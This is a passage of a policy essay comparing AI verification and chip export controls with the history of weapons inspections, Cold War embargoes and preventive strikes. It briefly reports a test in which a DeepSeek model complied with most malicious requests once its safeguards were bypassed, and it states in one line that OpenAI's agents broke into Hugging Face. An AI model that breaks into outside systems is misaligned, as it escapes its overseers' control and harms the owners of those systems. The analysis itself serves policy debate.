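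The United States ran a second operation without telling UNSCOM, using equipment attached to the inspectors' remote cameras. The operation collected information unrelated to banned weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. An American official told Washington Post reporter Gellman that the United States had not wanted to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi military communications.

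After the press exposed the spying in early 1999, diplomats said the inspections were unlikely to survive (Crossette, 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*). The inspections were also in doubt because inspectors had left before American and British air strikes in December 1998, Iraq was still refusing to meet its obligations, and the Security Council was divided. But the spying gave Iraq, which already wanted to keep inspectors out, a true accusation to make against them.

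For almost four years the IAEA made only annual checks of uranium it had left under seal in Iraq, according to its report, reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Governments relied instead on defectors' stories, satellite images and guesses based on Iraqi purchases. The United States and Britain came to argue that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

Inspectors returned in November 2002, and this time Iraq cooperated. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though they needed more time to finish. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American investigation with full access to the occupied country, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and confirmed nearly all the IAEA's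 nuclear findings.

Baute and Kelley both helped run these inspections and have reason to defend them, but the Survey Group's findings support their accounts. The failure in 2003 came from governments that trusted intelligence over inspections. Kelley writes that the US constantly pressed the nuclear team to say publicly that issues remained unsettled, and that it chose minor issues that would probably never be resolved. Inspections cannot prove a state innocent if a government can demand an answer to every remaining question.

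### Checking South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa built its bombs before it joined the NPT, so having them did not violate the treaty. By late 1989 it had completed six nuclear devices and made the uranium core of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. That autumn it declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium without explaining why it had produced the material. De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, one day after officials had finished shredding most of its secret documents.

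Inspectors therefore had to check a stockpile that no longer existed. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they began with the uranium. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 in the product and leaves less in the waste. The plant can't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount that enters must equal the total in the product and waste.

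Every 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If enrichment leaves 3.0 kilograms of that in the waste, the product should hold 4.1. If a government declared a product with only 3.1, the other kilogram might be in a secret bomb. The gap might also be a measurement error, because a small mistake in measuring the waste can, over many tonnes, add up to what looks like missing bomb material.

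The first calculation for South Africa's pilot plant showed an apparent gap in the uranium accounts. The inspectors examined thousands of operating records, including those from periods when the plant was idle, and estimated how much it could have produced. This reduced the gap to within normal uncertainty. They then audited the transfers of weapons-grade uranium to and from the bomb factory, and concluded that all of it had returned to civilian control.

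The inspectors also compared the surviving log books from the bombs' construction with handwritten lists from their dismantling, and matched identification numbers on the remaining parts. In July 1993 they watched workers fill two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete. They had to rely on South Africa's word for part of the account, because it had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it sent to the programme. Neither material can fuel a bomb of this kind.

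South Africa's cooperation reduced the work inspectors had to do. Kelley, the only weapons specialist on the IAEA's payroll who could investigate the bombs themselves, needed about 30 days in the field, though checking the uranium accounts took hundreds more person-days. South Africa granted every visit inspectors requested, but it had said in advance that it would not answer questions about its foreign suppliers or the military systems that would have delivered the bombs.

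Inspectors understood South Africa's nuclear weapons programme within six months, but the IAEA took until 2010 to formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Meanwhile, South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection and used it to make medical isotopes. It had also ended its chemical and biological weapons programmes, but *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that no international inspectors verified this.

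South Africa's case offers little evidence about how to persuade a state to disarm, because its leaders had already decided to. It does show that physical records can confirm an honest account years later. But the IAEA lost its own files on the day-to-day inspections in the late 1990s, found them in 2008 and then shredded some of them.

### The Soviet Union and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, 1991). The convention created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

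The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. It then expanded the weapons programme it had promised to end. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. By some estimates, the programme employed around 60,000 people at its peak.

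In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments suspected a leak, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the site. Moscow admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Foreign governments learned far more about the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors than through the convention.

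The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in September 1992 to exchange visits to biological sites. David Franz, an American participant, described the talks in an interview published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011). In October 1994 negotiators in Moscow were still bargaining over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors it could send and what the hosts could cover up. Franz thought the Americans had tried too hard to force confessions from Russian laboratory leaders and should have sent more scientists to work with them on a common problem.

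His explanation is plausible for civilian laboratories but explains less about the military ones, which Russia never opened to the visitors. The visits had also become reciprocal, so Russian teams toured plants owned by Pfizer, an American drug company with no part in any weapons programme. The exchange broke down in the mid-1990s without establishing what had happened to the Soviet programme.

Negotiators meanwhile tried to add inspections to the convention itself, including visits to randomly selected sites. The United States left those talks in 2001, and the proposal failed (Klotz 2019). American officials argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk.

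Biological weapons programmes are hard to inspect because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. But UNSCOM exposed Iraq's programme, including the factory at Al-Hakam, which Iraq had passed off as an animal feed plant. The Atlantic Council cites Iraq as evidence against the claim that nobody can verify a ban on biological weapons. Inspectors there had years of access and could compare Iraq's account with foreign suppliers' records, but no state has accepted such terms without first losing a war.

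### Iran under the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level suited to power stations, and keep no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium. It could enrich uranium only at Natanz, using up to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type.

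The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's whole permitted stock contained 7.4 kilograms of it. To build a bomb, Iran would first have had to produce more uranium while inspectors watched.

The inspectors' rights in Iran went well beyond ordinary safeguards. They could visit the enrichment plants every day, and instruments measured the level of enrichment continuously. Inspectors also monitored uranium ore and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, so that Iran could not easily equip a secret plant. A dispute over access to suspicious sites elsewhere could last up to 24 days.

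Iran kept to the agreement's limits, and continued to do so for a time after it lost relief from American sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Nine months later Iran was still within the limits, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). It began to abandon them on 8 May 2019.

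| Date | Enriched uranium, kg | Of which enriched up to 60%, kg |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2018 | 139.4 | 0 |
| 16 February 2019 | 163.8 | 0 |
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 (over the limit) | 0 |
| 8 February 2025 | 8,294.4 | 274.8 |
| 17 May 2025 | 9,247.6 | 408.6 |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,874.9 | 440.9 |

The last figures are estimates from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By then the stock was almost 49 times the old limit.

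The level of enrichment matters even more than the weight. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of other uranium. Enrichment reduces that to 26 kilograms at 3.67 per cent, 0.7 at 60 per cent, and 0.1 at 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons. By enriching uranium to 60 per cent, Iran had done nearly all the work of separation needed to reach 90 per cent. Norman reported in *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (2025) that, by an IAEA measure, Iran's 60 per cent uranium in May 2025 could have fuelled ten weapons if Iran had enriched it further.

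Iran reduced monitoring as its stock of enriched uranium grew. In February 2021 it ended the agreement's extra inspections, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under ordinary safeguards, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making. The IAEA wrote in May 2025 that it could never restore its record of centrifuge production. It also lost track of the uranium after Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025.

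Critics of the agreement say the inspections were weaker than they seemed, even while Iran complied. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had stored material or contaminated equipment from it at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 (The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). For more than two of those years, inspectors were confirming that Iran kept within the agreement's limits. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that opposed the agreement, accused the IAEA's leaders of holding back because awkward evidence might undermine the agreement.

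Iran's Permanent Mission replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no evidence of diversion to military use. The IAEA had never declared Iran free of undeclared material, and in 2019 it reported that it was still evaluating this. The agreement capped Iran's declared enrichment but did not settle what Iran had done in the past.

### Which lessons apply to AI

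Four cases are too few to isolate what makes inspections succeed. South Africa, for instance, cooperated partly because it had nothing left to hide. But Iraq and Iran both show the value of looking beyond what a state declares. Inspectors who may examine only the training runs that a developer reports would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha in the 1980s, when inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared.

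Inspectors with good access can still miss a weapons programme if the rules cover too little. In the early 2000s a Malaysian company made centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme, and IAEA safeguards missed this work because the factory held no nuclear material. AI rules that cover only large data centres could likewise miss a firm that improves a dangerous model on rented computers.

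Inspectors could partly replicate the checks on South Africa's uranium accounts by comparing the hours that a company's chips ran with the jobs it declared. On ten thousand H100s, an undeclared month-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 8 per cent of the year's capacity, so inspectors could detect it with accounts accurate to 5 per cent. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 1 per cent and fall within the margin of error.

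Inspectors can't account for every copy of a trained model, because copying its weights leaves the original unchanged. A company could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere. Inspectors therefore can't confirm that a dangerous model no longer exists, though they may be able to confirm that a data centre has stopped training.

Iraq destroyed weapons in secret, which made its denials hard to believe even once they were true. AI developers should therefore keep their training logs until inspectors have analysed them. However, preserved evidence may help someone else build the weapon. A US Army office, for example, published part of an Iraqi declaration online, including sensitive information on bomb design. An AI inspectorate would need secure archives from its first day.

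Independence is harder to achieve in AI inspection than it was in nuclear inspection. The IAEA borrowed weapons experts from nuclear states and their intelligence services, while an AI inspectorate would have to borrow many of its experts from the companies it inspects and their competitors. Governments should give the inspectorate tips, as they did in Iraq, but should receive only its findings in return. The inspectorate should also own and control its equipment, because the secret American operation in Iraq used the inspectors' cameras.

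Commercial ownership creates a problem that barely arose in three of the four cases. When Iraq or South Africa agreed to an inspection, the state controlled the sites. A government that signed an AI treaty would expose the secrets of private companies, which could lobby against the treaty as American industry did against biological weapons inspections. Commercial ownership also helps inspectors, because companies leave behind invoices, contracts and former employees. In Iraq, inspectors traced the secret purchasing network through tens of thousands of pages of telexes, brochures and orders.

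Inspectors can't promise that a country will be rewarded for compliance, because governments decide that. South Africa disarmed and its international isolation ended. Iraq cooperated with inspectors in 2002 and was invaded anyway, and Iran kept to the agreed limits on its nuclear programme but lost much of the sanctions relief it had been promised. Any government considering limits on its AI projects will know this history.

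An agreement between the United States and China would have one advantage over the deal with Iran. Each side's main reward would be the other's restraint, so a government that walked out would immediately lose what it had gained. But a collapse would also be much faster. Iran took almost three years after the American withdrawal to begin enriching uranium to 60 per cent, while a developer whose chips were still in place could restart a training run the same day.

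## What does cutting off chips and technology achieve, and whom does it harm?

A government that doubts a rival's promises can try to stop the rival from getting advanced chips. This requires no agreement or inspectors, but it works only if the rival can't buy the chips elsewhere. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the best AI chips, and so few firms manufacture them that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together cut off most of the supply.

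The United States government can cut off much of this supply alone through its "foreign direct product" rules, which require an American licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer.

The effect lasts longest when a state withholds chipmaking machines, because one machine makes chips for years and each chip can help train one model after another. It is shortest when the state withholds rented chips. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that rented chips worried him less because the owner can cut the customer off instantly, though he thought large-scale renting would eventually have to stop.

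### Controls on China from 2022 to 2026

The United States imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Their stated aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department.

That 2023 rule closed a gap in the first one, which had covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia had responded to the first rule by selling Chinese companies the H800, a chip with slower links. Amodei said that developers could train models in ways that got around this limit.

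Later rules covered more goods and more buyers. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory. A month later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models.

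The Trump administration then loosened several controls. In May 2025 it told officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In November, as part of a truce with China, it suspended for a year a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China agreed in the truce to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports.

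In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chip sales to China eligible for case-by-case approval. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

Before the latest rule tightened the controls again, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could lawfully rent one in Malaysia. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant"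 computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips to run a model for many users, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful time.

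Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

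### Shortages, smuggling and copied answers

Nearly all the direct evidence that Chinese developers lack chips comes from interested parties. Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. Its rival Z.AI has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Unnamed sources gave these details to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

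Z.AI instead released a model a quarter of that size, which it says matches models of two to three trillion parameters. If so, the company has improved its models despite the shortage.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage. Statements by Chinese officials that the controls are futile are no more reliable, because those officials want Washington to drop the controls.

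Smuggling has weakened the controls. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy up to 80,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. The United States is also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

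Amodei argued in 2025 that the controls were never really designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a purchase that large is much harder to hide. By that standard, the Supermicro case is a serious leak but doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage". But it asks Congress to clarify that such copying is illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear. American companies have responded by detecting and blocking the accounts. One of The Business Times' sources said these safeguards contributed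 to Z.AI's delay.

Blocking distillation is easier to defend than denying chips. A company that refuses to let competitors copy its product leaves everyone else free to use it, as long as its checks don't exclude honest customers by nationality.

China's own chips have not made up for those it cannot buy. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This doesn't necessarily mean Huawei's output will fall, since its share would also halve if Nvidia's output doubled and its own stayed the same. China also still struggles to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Amodei thinks Chinese chipmakers will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which he considers too late to matter because he expects the critical period to end by 2030.

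### How far behind are Chinese models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the best recent measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It measures how long open-weight models take to match earlier frontier scores, and it found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI has found a longer average lag for Chinese models of all kinds: seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

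Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the other two findings. If the best scores rose by 1 per cent a month, a model that scored 2.7 per cent lower would be nearly three months behind. The choice of test also matters. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests for models of every period, because each test reflects the period in which it was written.

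All these figures leave out unreleased American models, so the true gap may be larger.

### What would have happened without controls?

Nobody can tell from the size of the gap alone how much difference the controls have made. If Chinese models now trail by five months but would have trailed by four without the controls, the controls have set them back one month. If they would instead have led by three, the controls have set them back eight.

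One way to estimate the effect is to convert a shortage of computing into a delay. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and everyone learns the new methods at once, a developer with k times less computing than the leader reaches the same ability later by

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln 3

| How many times less computing the follower has | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3 months |
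| 1.9 | 7 months |
| 3 | 1 year |
| 9 | 2 years |
| 11 | 2 years and 2 months |

Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It believes that acting against both chip leaks and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead is plausible under the formula, but the present gap is small, since the formula equates a lag of three to seven months with less than a twofold shortage of computing power.

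Several things could explain why the gap is so small. Chinese developers may devote more of their chips to training, while American companies use theirs to serve customers. Chinese developers have also rented and smuggled chips, stockpiled them before new rules took effect, and trained their models on American models' answers. The formula also leaves out any new chips the follower acquires, which would shorten its delay.

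Nobody can observe how China would have developed without export controls. It might have spent less on its own chips, though Anthropic points out that Beijing's main semiconductor programmes began years before the controls. Without them, Nvidia would also have earned more from China and might have spent the money on research.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation. If their releases slow in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but any estimate of how many months would be largely a guess.

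### The precedent of CoCom

The United States and its allies tried something similar during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994, a committee in Paris called CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) kept common lists of goods that its members would not freely sell to communist countries. It grew to 17 members, consisting of most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. It was not based on a treaty, and its decisions had to be unanimous, so one government could block another's sale.

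Soviet computing lagged behind American computing. IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's compatible machines appeared only in the early 1970s. CoCom's export controls made it harder to buy the originals and the equipment to make them, but Soviet central planning was also bad at turning research into reliable products. Historians can't observe how Soviet computing would have developed without the controls, and analysts of Chinese AI face the same problem with chip controls.

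A lot of Western technology reached the Soviet Union despite export controls. American intelligence reported in 1985 that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western technology, much of it stolen or bought illegally. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold a Leningrad shipyard machine tools and controllers for shaping quieter submarine propellers. An employee of a Japanese trading company exposed the sale by informing CoCom. American officials called the damage enormous, though Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

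The allies bore costs for a policy that Washington largely drove. Britain broke with the stricter embargo on China in 1957 because it wanted the trade. In 1982, acting outside CoCom, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy resisted, and he gave up within five months. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that controls also cost the American economy $9.3 billion and eliminated 188,000 American jobs in 1985 alone.

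Far fewer firms make advanced chips today than made machine tools or ordinary computers in the 1980s, which gives today's controls an advantage over CoCom's. But CoCom had decades in which to preserve a lead of several years, whereas a lead of 93 days would disappear before officials could settle a dispute over a single licence. China also trades far more with the rest of the world than the Soviet Union did, so it can hurt the countries that cut it off.

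### The ethics of denial

Cutting off chips and technology doesn't kill anyone directly or destroy anything. Suppliers are also normally within their rights to refuse a sale, since a foreign company has no general claim to someone else's chips. A government can reverse a cutoff far more easily than a strike on a data centre.

Chip controls harm more than the small number of people in China who train frontier models, because hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses there need advanced chips too. The controls limit the harm by exempting less powerful hardware, and Amodei opposes banning game consoles. But chips that train a dangerous model can also run a tool for reading medical scans, so restricting them can harm patients and doctors who did not choose China's AI policy.

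The controls harm third countries too. Under the November rule, a Malaysian university may need a licence for chips that an American company next door can import without one. Asian data centres have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The controls also worsen the unequal access to computing that poorer states already face. If the danger is grave enough to justify this harm, the governments that impose the controls should help to offset it, for example by giving universities and hospitals abroad supervised access to computing.

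Denying chips to China may also make denial less effective later. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this, but the mechanism is real, because a guaranteed home market gives Huawei money and customers that help it improve its products. If China becomes self-sufficient in chips, the United States will no longer be able to slow Chinese AI by withholding them, or to offer them in exchange for concessions.

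The operator of a foreign data centre can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and can cut off access. If a ban on renting pushes the customer towards hidden chips inside China, outsiders lose both abilities.

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as 蔺 (2026) reported in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*. The charge of long-arm jurisdiction has some merit. Unlike refusing to sell American chips to China, deciding whom a data centre in Malaysia may serve imposes American law on people who had no part in making it. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), and China's controls on minerals showed that it can carry out such threats.

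The ministry has also complained about a ban on Chinese AI in US civilian agencies and about US sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry urged Washington to make good use of US-China talks on AI. Each new restriction makes those talks harder, though Beijing has an interest in presenting every control as an attack on cooperation.

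Supporters reply that leaving China's access open would be worse. Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress minorities and strengthen its army, and that better models would let it do so on a larger scale with fewer people. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

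These are serious reasons, and the evidence on repression doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. But Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and cheap Chinese models threaten its prices. Governments should weigh its arguments without letting it or Nvidia set policy.

### Does preserving a lead make AI safer?

Amodei argues that controls help safety by creating time. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be in front. He admitted that this might be futile. His September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI development among democracies follows the same logic, since companies with a large lead can slow down and stay ahead.

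The present lead of 93 days is far too small for that plan, since a quarter of it is about three weeks. No American law requires the leading companies to use a longer lead for safety, and the White House accord leaves the decision to them. Each of them has a commercial reason to keep going at full speed.

A lead can still improve safety somewhat, even if nobody slows down. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. If attackers get an equally capable open-weight model three months later, those bugs will already be fixed. Less competition may also reduce the pressure to release models before testing them properly.

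But slowing China does nothing about accidents at the leading companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no export control would have prevented it. In the race model described earlier, the risk of catastrophe is still 15 per cent if one state races and the other pauses. Holding back only the follower improves the leader's chance of winning without making the leader's own project safer.

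The US government's conduct also doesn't fit a policy aimed mainly at preventing catastrophe. It suspended a restriction as part of a deal to secure minerals. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The November rule that tightened control over rented chips also repealed the rule on model weights, even though people with copied weights could use a dangerous model without training it.

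The reasons given in the official texts are narrower. The 2022 controls were about military power and surveillance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to national security. Those aims may justify the controls, but a government that relies on them should say so rather than claim to be protecting humanity.

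To count as a safety measure, export controls should come with limits on the leading country too. The United States would have to require its own developers to use part of any lead for safety work, with embedded evaluators to check that they did. It should also offer to relax the controls if China accepted the same limits and let inspectors track the chips it received. China might refuse, but the offer would give it a way to get chips other than smuggling them or building its own.

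## What happened when states sabotaged or bombed weapons programmes?

A government that cannot stop a rival from buying what it needs can still try to destroy what the rival has built. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2007. Most took place during existing wars. The others were mainly preventive, meaning that they were aimed at a danger that might arise later but was not imminent.

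The attackers usually hoped to delay the programmes. As with export controls, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so any delay is harder to establish than the damage.

### Iraq's reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs". Israel attacked before start-up partly because hitting a working reactor could have caused a meltdown. According to Fuhrmann, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

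The intelligence was accurate about the building but weaker on the danger it posed. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. French technicians worked there, the IAEA inspected it, and France could have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. But Israel had some reason to distrust these safeguards. Iraq went on to hide weapons work from IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha, the site where Osirak stood, for most of the 1980s.

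The main argument against the Osirak raid is that it led Iraq to work on a bomb in secret. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, a harder and slower route to the bomb. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

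Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq never replaced the reactor and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Modern War Institute at West Point considers the raid a success in its immediate aim but arguably a failure for Israel's long-term security.

Both sides can be right, because the effect of a strike can change over time. Suppose that without a strike there is a 30 per cent chance that a government will seek a bomb, which would take it five years to build. A strike doubles the time to ten years but raises the chance to 90 per cent. Between the fifth year and the tenth, the strike removes a 30 per cent risk that the government has a bomb, but after the tenth year it raises that risk from 30 to 90 per cent.

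In Iraq, war interrupted the second period just as it was beginning. The American-led coalition defeated Saddam in 1991 and let inspectors dismantle the programme. The coalition had gone to war over Kuwait, which was unrelated to Osirak, so Israel could not have counted on this when it bombed the reactor.

### Syria's reactor, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building at al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Israel had photographs from inside it, which showed a reactor similar to one in North Korea. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium.

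Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Fuhrmann reports that Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. The Israeli raid drew very little blowback. Few leaders condemned it, and Israel did not officially admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. There is no reliable public count of the dead.

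Syria bulldozed the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor. Inspectors who visited in 2008 found uranium particles, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria is not known to have built another. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the jihadist group Islamic State later controlled the area around the site.

Israel's strike on Syria's secret reactor is the strongest case for preventive strikes. It destroyed the one plant that mattered before it began operating, and no war followed. But neither Israel nor the United States gave the IAEA its evidence before the raid, so inspectors had no chance to try the milder alternative of demanding access while the reactor was still standing. Syria might have refused or stalled, but finishing the reactor would have been much harder once photographs of it were public.

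### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010 while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Journalists and former officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. IAEA reports show that the number of machines enriching uranium there fell from 4,920 in late May 2009 to 3,772 in late January 2010, which is consistent with serious trouble at the plant. But this type of centrifuge broke often anyway, and Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, rose from 1,339 to 2,065 kilograms over the same months.

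Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence for a serious setback was circumstantial. Iran replaced the machines, output recovered, and the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed. Obama administration officials estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, according to the New York Times.

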